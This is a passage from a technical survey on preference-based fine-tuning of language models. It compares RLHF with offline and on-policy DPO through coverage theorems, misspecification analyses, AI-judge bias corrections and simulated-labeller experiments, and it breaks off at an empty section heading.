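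In this theorem, the reward model is trained once, on the same existing preference pairs that DPO uses. RLHF's advantage therefore comes from using fresh, unlabeled responses to keep the policy near the reference model, which doesn't correct errors in the reward. For both methods, the upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the starting model's responses and C is smaller for RLHF.

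That C can still be huge. If R′ is 1 and β is 0.1, the KL limit is 20, so a response that the policy gives half the time could be e⁴⁰ times as likely as before.

#### Adding fresh responses to DPO

Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the old preference pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled responses from the current policy. It needs no reward model or value model, so it is a fairly clean test of what fresh responses contribute without new judgements.

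The first test compared HyPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per method. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2 per cent to 46.4 and cut the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was smaller in general chat, where Meta's open model Llama 3 8B scored 30.7 per cent with HyPO and 28.4 with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length.

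HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues accept that coverage may not explain all of PPO's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than an implicit one. Their counterexample is also weaker when a model can generalise, because it treats the three responses as unrelated. They show that when responses share features, DPO can correctly raise the probability of a best response that is missing from the data, while lowering the probability of every response in the data.

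#### Offline training with caution

Some of DPO's weakness comes from relying on estimates based on very few samples, rather than from the age of the data. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) constructs a case with one common action that succeeds three times in four and a great many rare actions that succeed half the time. Each rare action appears about once in the data, so those that happened to succeed look perfect. A method that uses these estimates uncorrected puts at least half its probability on the rare actions. A pessimistic method, which lowers its estimates for actions that seldom appear, learns well from the same data.

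Song and colleagues conjectured that a KL penalty alone would fail if the data covered only the best policy. Liu's case confirms this kind of failure for observed rewards, but not for preference labels. In a similarly simple setting, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) states that covering the best policy is necessary and sufficient for offline learning. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds pessimism to DPO itself, using a different penalty. Proofs that offline DPO fails therefore do not show that every offline method must fail.

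### How one round improves the next

Fresh labels have a separate advantage because they add information the old pairs lack. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this can save.

The analysis covers softmax linear policies, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Every response has a fixed list of numerical features, such as warmth and length. The policy multiplies the starting model's probability for a response by exp(θ · features), then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Training changes only the weights, θ. Some weights, θ*, give the best policy exactly and lie within a distance R of the starting weights. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. Each round of on-policy DPO fits new weights to that round's pairs alone, with accurate labels and the starting model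 as a fixed reference.

Coverage here is measured on features of the replies, such as warmth. If warmth varies 100 times as much among the best policy's replies as among the current policy's, C is at least 100, because the current policy's pairs rarely contain both a warm reply and a cold one. Kim and colleagues use the largest C among all policies within distance r of the best one. This maximum can be as large as e^(2r), and it shrinks to 1 as r goes to zero.

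Any method whose labels all come from the starting model's pairs needs, in the worst case, on the order of

C/ε² labels

to bring the weights within ε of θ*. Offline DPO falls under this bound, and so does on-policy RLHF with a frozen reward model, whose scores add no information about what people prefer.

On-policy DPO escapes the bound because each batch comes from a better policy than the last. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a batch of n labels takes the error from r to a new value given by

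(new error)² = C(r)/n.

Suppose the starting error is 5, each batch has 22,026 labels (about e¹⁰), and C(r) is e^(2r), the worst case the theory allows.

| Round | Error before | C at that error | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.007 |

The first batch is mostly uninformative, but it changes the policy enough that each label in the second batch is thousands of times more informative. If the same 66,000 labels were all collected on the starting model's pairs, the error would be about 0.58. Further rounds barely help, because sampling noise in a batch of this size now determines the error. The actual proof has much larger constants (the leading one is 52, before factors that grow with the number of features), so the table shows the pattern, not how many labels would be needed in practice.

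Kim and colleagues put the total for on-policy DPO at about C · ln(1/ε) labels. At ε = 0.01, that is 4.6C, against 10,000C for offline training. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of on-policy training, because their full result is the larger of C · ln(R/ε) and R²/ε². The second term still grows as 1/ε², but without the factor C. With C at 22,026 and R at 5, the second term is larger, at 250,000 labels. Offline training would need about 220 million, so the saving is roughly 900-fold rather than 2,000-fold. Fresh labels save much less when the starting model already covers the best responses well. If C were 5 and R were 1, on-policy training would need 10,000 labels and offline training 50,000.

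Fresh data also saves few labels in the first round. The guarantee holds only if each batch is larger than a threshold of order C, so that round needs as many labels as it would offline. If the starting model offered condolences once in a million tries, labellers would see on average 500,000 pairs before they could compare condolences with another reply, however often the developers planned to update the policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a stronger result, that the number of labels online DPO needs can grow exponentially in 1/β unless the starting model has good coverage. This is because sampling from the current policy does not by itself lead to responses that the policy hardly ever gives.

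#### Choosing half the responses in advance

Kim and colleagues therefore propose a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, so it does not rely on the policy to produce rare responses. The fixed distribution is computed before training to minimize the worst-case uncertainty about any response. For the two replies to the grieving user, it would draw each half the time, so half of its pairs would contain both. With this mixture, two rounds suffice, and the number of labels no longer involves C but is of order dR²/ε², where d is the number of features.

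The method requires solving a design problem for every prompt over its possible responses, whose features must be known. This is feasible for a small set of options but hardly for free text. The paper's experiments do not include this sampler.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines existing labelled pairs with fresh labels and adds a bonus for unfamiliar responses. The method has the same full name as HyPO, but HyPO collects no new labels.

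### On-policy DPO on real models

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In each of five rounds, the current policy wrote two summaries per post and a larger reward model picked the winner. The offline baseline made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved markedly, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. Both methods used the same labeller, but on-policy DPO trained on five times as many distinct pairs. This is a serious confound because the theory is stated in terms of the number of labels. Training offline on the shuffled pairs from all five rounds would help separate the effect of fresh data from that of more data.

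In general chat, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8 |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2 |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4 |

Offline DPO achieved about 70 per cent of the on-policy improvement, so the difference is real but much smaller than the formula's ratio of 10,000 to 4.6. The improvement was measured by win rate, whereas the formula concerns distance between weights. A well-trained chat model also probably covers good answers to everyday requests quite well.

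Each experiment took its labels from a frozen reward model, although the theorem assumes accurate labels. Fresh responses therefore helped even without new human judgements, at least for three to five rounds and according to an AI judge. The reward models were presumably accurate enough over that range, but the experiments were too short to show how long this would last.

### How far the assumptions carry

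Not every on-policy method improves coverage. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six, and plain policy-gradient training makes that response exponentially rarer while the average reward keeps rising. Training pushes each response up or down in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, so a common, decent response can gain faster than a rarer, excellent one and take probability from it. This can happen even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent it. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each round of DPO finds the exact minimum of its loss.

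The two papers also give opposite advice about the reference model. Huang and colleagues recommend resetting it repeatedly to the latest policy, so that each stage needs only a small, easy improvement. Kim and colleagues keep it fixed, because repeated resets end in a policy that gives only the highest-scoring response. They observed a slight decline of this kind with REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward and resets the reference each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8 per cent in round three and was 42.9 per cent by round five. The two groups disagree mostly about the goal. Huang and colleagues want the highest average reward, which makes sense only if the reward is right.

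The size of the offline disadvantage also depends on the goal. Developers may only need to know which response is best, not the exact probability of each. For that goal, Kang (2026) proves in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that about ln(1/ε) comparisons from the starting model are enough, as long as the best response leads every other by a clear margin. The constant factor depends on how often the starting model's pairs reveal that lead, so poor coverage still increases the number of comparisons needed. A clear margin also may not exist for letters of condolence, where many replies are about equally good.

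All of Kim and colleagues' DPO results rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences, such as people preferring reply A to B, B to C and C to A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It mainly analyses a relative of DPO that rewards a response for its chance of beating the sampled alternatives, and shows that more on-policy data is not always better, even when every label accurately records a preference. Strongly on-policy sampling and large updates can make the policy oscillate from round to round when preferences are cyclic, and similar settings can make it collapse onto a few responses when preferences are consistent. The paper finds similar behaviour in DPO.

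Wrong labels are the larger concern for unverifiable rewards. Kim and colleagues state that if the labeller departs from the true preferences, on-policy DPO converges to the labeller's preferences instead. They quantify this for a variant that trains on a reward model's scores. Its error falls quickly with each round until it reaches the reward model's own error, and more rounds or responses don't reduce it further. The fast rate thus assumes fresh responses with fresh, correct labels, and a policy class that contains the best policy. If a frozen reward model overrates padding, the same mechanism would lead the policy to long replies in fewer rounds.

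## Mathematical results on reward error

The amount a scoring error can distort the policy depends on the error's size and the strength of the KL penalty. The choice of method may also matter, depending on what the reward model and the policy can represent and how much data they learn from.

### How a small error grows

In the formula for the best policy, overrating a reply by δ multiplies its odds by exp(δ/β), which is about 148 when δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a short, warm letter of condolence and a padded one, and the warm letter deserves 0.3 points more. With correct scores and β at 0.1, the best policy writes the warm letter 95 per cent of the time. Overrating the padded letter by 0.5 points cuts that to 12 per cent. With β at 1, the same error only cuts it from 57 to 45 per cent. A heavier penalty (a larger β) limits the damage, but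 it also gives up most of the gain from correct scores.

An error on rare responses is harder to notice. Suppose the reference model pads 1 per cent of its letters, all letters deserve the same score, and the reward model scores the padded ones half a point too high. With β at 0.1, the best policy pads 60 per cent of its letters. Only about 2 per cent of pairs drawn from the reference model compare a padded letter with a plain one, so the error would barely affect the results of a test on held-out pairs. Liu and colleagues make the general point in their survey that a reward model can be accurate on average over the collected comparisons and still be badly wrong on the responses that optimisation selects.

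The same arithmetic applies to DPO. If people are evenly split between padded and plain letters, but the padded letter is labelled better 62 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores padded letters half a point higher. A DPO policy that fits those labels exactly multiplies the odds of padding by 148.

### When RLHF and DPO reach the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy, with the same errors. The reward models and the policies must be able to express the same set of reward functions, and each stage of training must find its exact optimum. For the result to hold with a reference model, the policy class must also contain the best policy for each loss. The result holds for any number of preference pairs, however poorly they cover the possible responses.

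The proof is easiest to follow when the KL penalty to a reference model is replaced by a bonus for varied responses. Any policy π can then serve as a reward model that scores a response y by its log probability, log π(y). Fitting such a reward model to the preference pairs gives the best-fitting score, log π̂(y). The optimal policy for reinforcement learning on that score has probabilities proportional to exp(score), so it is π̂, the same policy that DPO would fit to the pairs directly.

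This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' proof that offline DPO needs wider coverage than RLHF. But they limit the reward model's scores to a fixed range and put no such limit on DPO's implicit reward, so the two methods optimize over different sets of reward functions.

On-policy sampling does not change the conclusion either, because a frozen reward model's scores add no information about what people prefer. At most, sampling may help a real optimiser find a good policy.

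### Why online training won anyway

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theory on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of small open language models. They trained every policy with the DPO loss and the same settings, whereas many earlier comparisons set PPO against DPO and so changed the optimiser along with the data. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the offline DPO policy, was trained on the same pairs and had one extra layer. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair.

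Online DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, by 10 to 12 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about that size when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. An online round also improved a policy that offline DPO had already trained, without any new human labels.

The researchers considered several explanations and found each of them insufficient:

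- **A better-enforced KL penalty.** Both kinds of run used the same regulariser, and the gap remained.
- **An easier search.** If extra on-policy pairs made a good policy easier to find, more of them should have helped. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate.
- **Broader data for the reward model.** The human-labelled summaries came from many different policies, which might suit a reward model better than a policy. The researchers built a narrower dataset from the starting policy's summaries alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. An online round after offline DPO still helped.
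- **Better judgement of unfamiliar responses.** The reward model did pick better summaries from new samples than DPO's implicit reward did. But it was also more accurate on held-out pairs of the familiar kind, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

Swamy and colleagues also doubt that on-policy samples have value in themselves, but one of their own results makes that idea more plausible. On the narrower dataset, where the offline pairs already came from the starting policy, an online round from that policy only roughly matched offline DPO. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from training offline on other models' summaries. The researchers say these factors are hard to rule out conclusively.

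The remaining explanation is that judging is easier to learn than generating. A reward model gives a finished letter a single score. A policy has to choose the first word with every possible continuation in mind, so DPO's implicit reward must encode how to write the letter as well as how good it is. Networks of the same size may be able to represent either function, but they tend to learn simpler functions from fewer examples. RLHF first finds a fairly simple reward and then searches only among policies that are optimal for it, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

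If this account is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. With two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, an online round added about one percentage point at most. A second test used ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it can copy it, so generating is no harder than judging. Online training gained nothing on this test. The policy could still improve, since another pass of offline DPO gained a little.

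These tests make the explanation plausible for summaries, but two-word summaries may also leave little room for any method to improve. A preference for simple rewards helps only if people's real criteria are simple. For example, a reward model could learn the simple rule that longer letters are kinder, which might fit many labels, instead of learning what makes a letter comforting.

### When a model cannot express the target

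Misspecification means that the model class cannot express the true reward or the best policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse its effects assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure success as the true reward minus the KL penalty. Their version of RLHF trains the reward model once, on pairs from the reference model, while online DPO gets true preference labels for its new pairs.

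| Reward model class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Adequate | Too weak | RLHF does at least as well as offline or online DPO |
| Too weak | Adequate | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Too weak | Too weak, with matching classes | RLHF equals offline DPO, and online DPO can beat both |
| Too weak | Too weak, with one class more expressive | Either method can win |

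Their examples use three responses. Suppose condolences and a practical list are each worth 12 points, and a muddle of the two is worth 0. The reference model produces each with probability 1/3, and β is 1. In the weak class, the muddle is exactly halfway between the two good replies.

#### Only the policy is too weak

A policy from this class can make the muddle rare only by making one of the good replies rare as well. It can also favour one good reply over the other by no more than about 55 to 1. RLHF, with an accurate reward model, accepts the trade. It gives condolences 87 per cent of the time and the muddle 12 per cent, and almost abandons the list. (It could equally well have kept the list and abandoned the condolences.)

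DPO trains the policy to match people's preferences between paired replies. People like the two good replies equally, so DPO keeps them equally likely, and the muddle's probability stays at a third. Fresh pairs with perfectly accurate labels do not help. Online DPO ends at the same policy, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme that brings its updates closer to RLHF's when the classes are adequate.

#### Only the reward model is too weak

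If the policy is unrestricted but the reward model is limited, the reward model has to give the muddled reply a score halfway between those of the other two replies. People like those two equally, so all three get the same score. Reinforcement learning then leaves the reference model unchanged, and the policy gives the muddled reply as often as before. DPO does not have this limit, and its policy would give the muddled reply about three times in a million.

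DPO has this advantage because it learns directly from the true preferences. In many iterative DPO runs, a frozen reward model picks the winners, so its systematic errors carry over into the preference pairs. The theorem's protection probably does not apply to these runs.

#### Both are too weak

If both classes have the same limits, RLHF and offline DPO learn the same reward and reach the same policy, but online DPO can do better. In an example where the condolences are worth 24 points, the list 12 and the muddle 0, offline DPO gives the condolences 59 per cent of the time and the muddle 28 per cent. Online DPO gives the condolences 87 per cent of the time and the muddle 12 per cent.

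Online DPO gains because the mix of pairs it trains on changes. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO's fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. When no setting fits every pair, the fit therefore favours the common ones. A third of the informative offline pairs compare the list with the muddle, and these push the policy towards the list. As online DPO learns to prefer condolences, it produces fewer of these pairs, so they influence the policy less. RLHF might gain in the same way if its reward model were retrained on fresh labels, but the comparison does not include that variant.

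When the reward model class and the policy class differ in expressiveness, a better reward model does not guarantee a better result. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, a more flexible reward model overstates how much better the good replies are. Reinforcement learning then pushes a restricted policy to a worse extreme than DPO does.

They tested the cases on GPT-2-large, using another model's scores as the measure of true quality. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, but online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was too. However, in the runs with an adequate reward model, RLHF trained directly on the scores that defined true quality, which no developer of a chat assistant could do.

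### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Even when a model class contains the right answer, training on too few comparisons can produce a poor estimate of it. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO's target is harder to learn than a reward model's. DPO's value for each token must include what the reference model is likely to write next and how good that would be, so the target mixes people's preferences with the reference model's behavior. For the same reason, they expect the policy to be misspecified more often than a reward model of the same size.

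They quantify this for responses of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k out of d features, while DPO's target for that token can depend on all d. With n comparisons, the squared error in predicted score differences is on the order of

d/n for DPO, and k log d / n for a separate reward model.

With d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the two errors are 0.1 and 0.0069, so the reward model is about 14 times as accurate. If 5 per cent of the features mattered instead of 1 per cent, the advantage would be about threefold. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of the features matter in a real reward model with frozen features.

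The proved advantage over DPO holds only for an impractical method. The error of 0.0069 requires limiting the reward model to k features, which means searching through combinations of features. The practical method penalises the total size of the weights and guarantees only √(k log d / n), or 0.083, which is barely better than DPO's 0.1. The proof that DPO cannot beat d/n also applies only when n is of order d², about a million comparisons here. At that size, the practical method's guarantee is 0.0083, which is worse than the d/n of 0.001.

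The general claim has some experimental support. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding on held-out accuracy. Neither experiment explicitly limited the number of features, so ordinary training may already benefit from simple rewards.

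### What an AI judge's labels change

Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that people prefer one response with the probability that an AI judge does. The results above also apply to the judge's preferences. If both model classes can express those preferences, RLHF and DPO will both reach the policy that is best according to the judge. A crude preference for length might be easier to express than human taste, so training could look well specified while optimizing for the wrong preferences.

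Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, quantify how little extra labels do about such a bias. Their formula gives the expected squared error of a single training update, compared with the update that unlimited human labels would give. With N AI labels and no human ones, it is

B² + σ²/N,

where B is the judge's bias, measured by its effect on the average update, and σ² is the variance from one label to the next. With n human labels alone, the error is σ²/n, if human labels vary as much. Suppose σ² is 1 and B is 0.1. A million AI labels then give an error of 0.010001, about the same as 100 human labels, and a billion would do no better. With a bias of 0.01, the million AI labels would be worth nearly 10,000 human ones.

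Random mistakes have a milder effect than bias, but collecting more labels does not average them out. If a judge flips one label in five at random, a true preference of 73 per cent appears as 64 per cent, and the learned lead shrinks from 1 point to about 0.57. The order of the two replies stays right, and a smaller β can make up for the shrinkage, but no similar adjustment can correct a judge that ranks the padded letter first.

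#### Using human labels to subtract the bias

Adding a few human labels to a large pool of AI labels barely reduces the bias. If 1,000 human labels join 99,000 AI labels on similar pairs, 99 per cent of the bias remains. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead have the judge label the human-labelled pairs too. They calculate the DPO loss on those pairs with each set of labels, and subtract the difference from the loss on the AI-labelled data. If the judge chose the longer reply in 70 per cent of pairs and people chose it in 55 per cent of the same pairs, the correction would offset that 15-point excess.

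The bound on the remaining shortfall has one term that shrinks as AI labels accumulate and another that depends on ν/n, where ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. To keep the second term the same size, a judge that disagrees with people on 10 per cent of pairs therefore needs a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40 per cent.

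Fully correcting the bias adds noise, because a small human sample gives a noisy estimate of it. Frankel and colleagues show that no unbiased combination of this kind can bring the error below S/n, where S is the part of the variance in human-label updates that cannot be predicted from the AI labels. If the two kinds of update have a correlation of 0.8, S is 0.36σ², so even with unlimited AI labels, each human label counts for slightly under three used alone. Their method leaves some bias in place to reduce noise. With 1,000 human labels and the same correlation, the ideal setting removes about 97 per cent of a bias of 0.1, but only about 22 per cent of a bias of 0.01.

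Subtracting a judge's bias can become less reliable as the policy changes, just as a frozen reward model can. Xia and colleagues give each human-labelled pair more weight if the model that writes the AI-labelled responses would be likely to produce it. In their method for fresh responses, that model is the current policy. As the policy moves away from the responses that people judged, a few pairs can dominate the estimate. The algorithm limits this by clipping extreme weights, but the theory assumes no clipping.

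Xia and colleagues tested the correction with judges deliberately biased towards the first response, the longer one or the one closest to the judge's own style. These judges agreed with the target labels 63 to 67 per cent of the time. The corrected methods did better than naive mixtures of the two kinds of label. But in the summary and dialogue tests, the target labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, so those tests show that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's labels.

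### Working out which case applies

Shi and colleagues knew which case applied because they had frozen the layers themselves. Developers cannot observe the true reward or the best policy, so they have to rely on indirect checks.

One check is to train reward models of several sizes on the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller or larger than the policy were about equally good at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that reward model size was not the constraint on that task. Another check is to compare a reward model with DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs, using the same starting checkpoint and data. If the reward model does clearly better, that is a reason to train one separately.

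A reward model's low accuracy is harder to interpret when the reward is unverifiable. Because people often disagree, a model that matches 70 per cent of labels may already have reached the highest accuracy the labels allow. Collecting several judgements on each pair would help to estimate that limit.

Developers need some fresh human comparisons of responses that the policy has only recently learned to give. If the reward model does badly on these comparisons but improves after retraining, the problem was probably the old data. If only a larger reward model does well, the original model class was probably too weak. Comparing an AI judge with people on the same responses would expose a bias that can't be found by checking whether the judge agrees with the reward model trained on its labels.

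These checks can identify a weak component, but they seldom determine which method to choose. Large networks are flexible but imperfect, and a reward model and a policy are unlikely to have exactly the same limits. Most real runs therefore fall in the last row of the table, where either method can win according to the theorems.

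## Simulated-labeller experiments on fresh data

In these experiments, a large gold reward model replaces human labellers, so researchers can measure true quality throughout training. It labels the training pairs and later evaluates the policies trained on them.

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this design in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) to investigate why training on fresh responses beats training on a fixed dataset. Many later papers start from the explanations they tested.

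### One set of labels for both kinds of training

The experiment used four public datasets of preference pairs. OpenAI's dataset contains summaries, and Anthropic's two contain dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. For each dataset, the experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a gold model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels.
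2. The gold model relabelled every pair.
3. In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. In the online arm, a proxy model of the same size first learned from the relabelled pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the winner, and the policy trained on the result.

Both arms got all their information about the gold model's preferences from the same pairs, so an advantage for online training is as puzzling here as in Swamy and colleagues' experiment.

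Both arms used the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO. For one pair it is

(β · g − ½)²,

where g is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus the log-ratio of the other one. DPO's loss keeps falling as g grows, while IPO's is smallest when g is 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the usual setting in these experiments, that gap is 5. A pair stops pushing the policy once the odds of the preferred response over the other have risen 148-fold.

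Tang and colleagues plotted quality against the KL divergence from the starting model, because runs with different learning rates and lengths are hard to compare step by step. They measured quality as the win rate on 2,048 prompts, as judged by the gold model, against a fixed policy trained online on the gold model's verdicts. The comparison does not account for the greater amount of computation that online training requires.

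For both online and offline policies, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell, as expected from over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap between the best win rates was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tuning does not explain the online advantage, because the online runs used the same settings throughout, while the offline results pooled several learning rates, values of β and training lengths.

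### Five possible explanations

#### More varied responses

An online policy is trained on responses from every stage of its own training, which may be more varied than a fixed dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. They shuffled the pairs because training on them in the original order reproduces the online run, with the same starting point and the same updates. The new policy therefore trained on the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy, but in random order.

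Shuffling the pairs removed most of the advantage. The policy did little better than one trained on the original offline pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. Unlike Kim and colleagues' summary experiment, this comparison held the number of pairs constant, and it showed that their order still mattered on most tasks.

As the researchers shuffled more thoroughly, performance stayed constant at first and then dropped sharply. Responses therefore need to be fairly recent, but they don't have to come from the latest version of the policy. This supports training DPO in short rounds and fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the large gap was between offline training and all the schedules that renewed the responses.

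#### Better responses

To test whether offline training does worse because the stored responses are mediocre, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the gold model choose the winner. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point and remained much worse than the policy that wrote them. IPO's theory predicts that the trained policy should improve on the one that wrote the data, but it assumes that the data could include any possible response, which is never true in practice.

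The researchers then varied which model wrote each response. Training went better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairing responses from an online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps worked poorly, despite the contrast between them. The original pairs were hard to improve on, probably because the starting model had already learned to imitate both responses in every pair, so those responses were close to what it would write.

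Closeness matters, probably because a policy can fit labels on letters it almost never writes without changing much of what it does write. As a rough calculation, suppose the starting model would write each of two excellent letters once in a billion tries. IPO can reach its target for this pair by making the better letter 148 times as likely, but the policy would still write it only about once in seven million tries. The effect is less extreme in real models, because they generalise from one letter to similar ones.

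#### More accurate judgement

The proxy agreed with the gold model on about 70 to 90 per cent of its training pairs, while the offline policies' implicit rewards peaked at around 70 per cent. The proxy was also more accurate on responses from the online run, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the proxy's training pairs. Labels on fresh responses therefore became less reliable, which Tang and colleagues say partly explains why true quality eventually fell.

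Among offline policies, accuracy at ranking the stored response pairs had little correlation with win rate. Online policies ranked slightly fewer than half of those pairs correctly, yet generated better responses than offline policies did. In all the runs, the likelihood of the dataset's preferred responses fell during training, most steeply in the offline runs. Offline policies often learned to rank a pair correctly by making the better response less likely and the worse one much less likely.

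These findings are compatible with Swamy and colleagues' view that judging is easier to learn than generating. The proxy in Tang and colleagues' experiment had an extra advantage, because it took both responses as input together while the policy scored each one separately. But Swamy and colleagues' reward model lacked this advantage and still judged better than DPO's implicit reward.

No policy, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. If the gold model's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, an optimal policy would rank every pair correctly. The policies were therefore probably far from the exact optimum assumed in the proofs that RLHF and DPO are equivalent.

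#### A loss that contrasts pairs

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training does worse because of the loss, which rewards a growing gap between two responses even if both become less likely. They replaced it with "best of two", which trains the policy to imitate the preferred response and ignores the other. Online training kept its advantage on two of the three tasks they report, but on the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training did as well or slightly better.

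With this loss, however, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. The order of the data seems to matter mainly when the policy learns from the contrast between the winning and losing responses. Imitation makes the winner more likely whether or not the policy would have written it, so stored responses stay useful for longer. But the policy also imitates the winner when both responses are bad.

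#### A larger policy

The researchers repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and the same small proxy. On two of the three tasks, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online pairs narrowed considerably as the policies grew. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed much more slowly, and the results on Chatbot Arena were unclear. Larger policies may be less sensitive to the order of their data but still depend on which responses it contains.

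A narrower gap could also mean that a large policy gains less from online training when the scorer stays the same. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average gain from RLHF with a 32-billion-parameter reward model fell from 4.4 to 1.9 per cent as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Those experiments did not include offline training, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

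### Coverage in total and coverage at each step

The shuffled dataset had exactly the same coverage as the online run, yet it produced worse policies. This seems to contradict the mathematical results, in which much of the value of fresh data comes from coverage. Part of the disagreement arises because the papers use "coverage" differently. Tang and colleagues mean the set of responses that appear anywhere in the data, while Song and colleagues' theorem concerns all the responses a policy could give. An online run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each produces 128,000 pairs, which leave almost every possible response unseen, so offline training on those pairs can go wrong without contradicting the theorem.

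Kim and colleagues' analysis comes closer to explaining the order effect, because it measures coverage separately for each round. Shuffling the dataset leaves total coverage unchanged, but the policy then trains on late responses at the beginning, when it would almost never write them, and on early responses at the end, when it has mostly stopped writing them. On this account, slight shuffling would do little harm, because the policy changes little over a few steps.

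This explanation is incomplete. If training reached the exact minimum of its loss on the whole dataset, the order of the pairs wouldn't matter. The harm from shuffling must therefore depend on how real networks learn in a limited number of steps, which these coverage theorems leave out. They also don't predict that Chatbot Arena would be an exception.

### Small models and a simulated judge

The models in Tang and colleagues' experiment were small, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger ones might behave differently. The gold model's preferences are also easier to learn than people's. It always labels the same comparison the same way, and it belongs to the same model family as the proxy, so the proxy may imitate it unusually well. That would favour the online arm, which gets all its labels from the proxy.

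The experiments did not include PPO, because it is designed for fresh responses and has no obvious offline version. The results therefore compare data sources under IPO and a simple imitation loss. They do not show whether on-policy RLHF with PPO is better than iterative DPO.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the use of old responses in policy-gradient training, including GRPO. As responses get older, a few of the probability ratios in these methods become very large and dominate the update. The researchers made smaller updates when this happened and chose a better baseline, which kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old. They tested this on mathematics, reasoning and tool use, so it is unclear how well it would work with a learned reward that is itself going out of date.

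### When stored responses do as well

Later experiments with models of up to about 9 billion parameters confirm that fresh responses often help, but in some, stored responses do as well or better. Most of these experiments get all their labels from a reward model, then measure win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with a separate AI judge.

#### Open-ended requests

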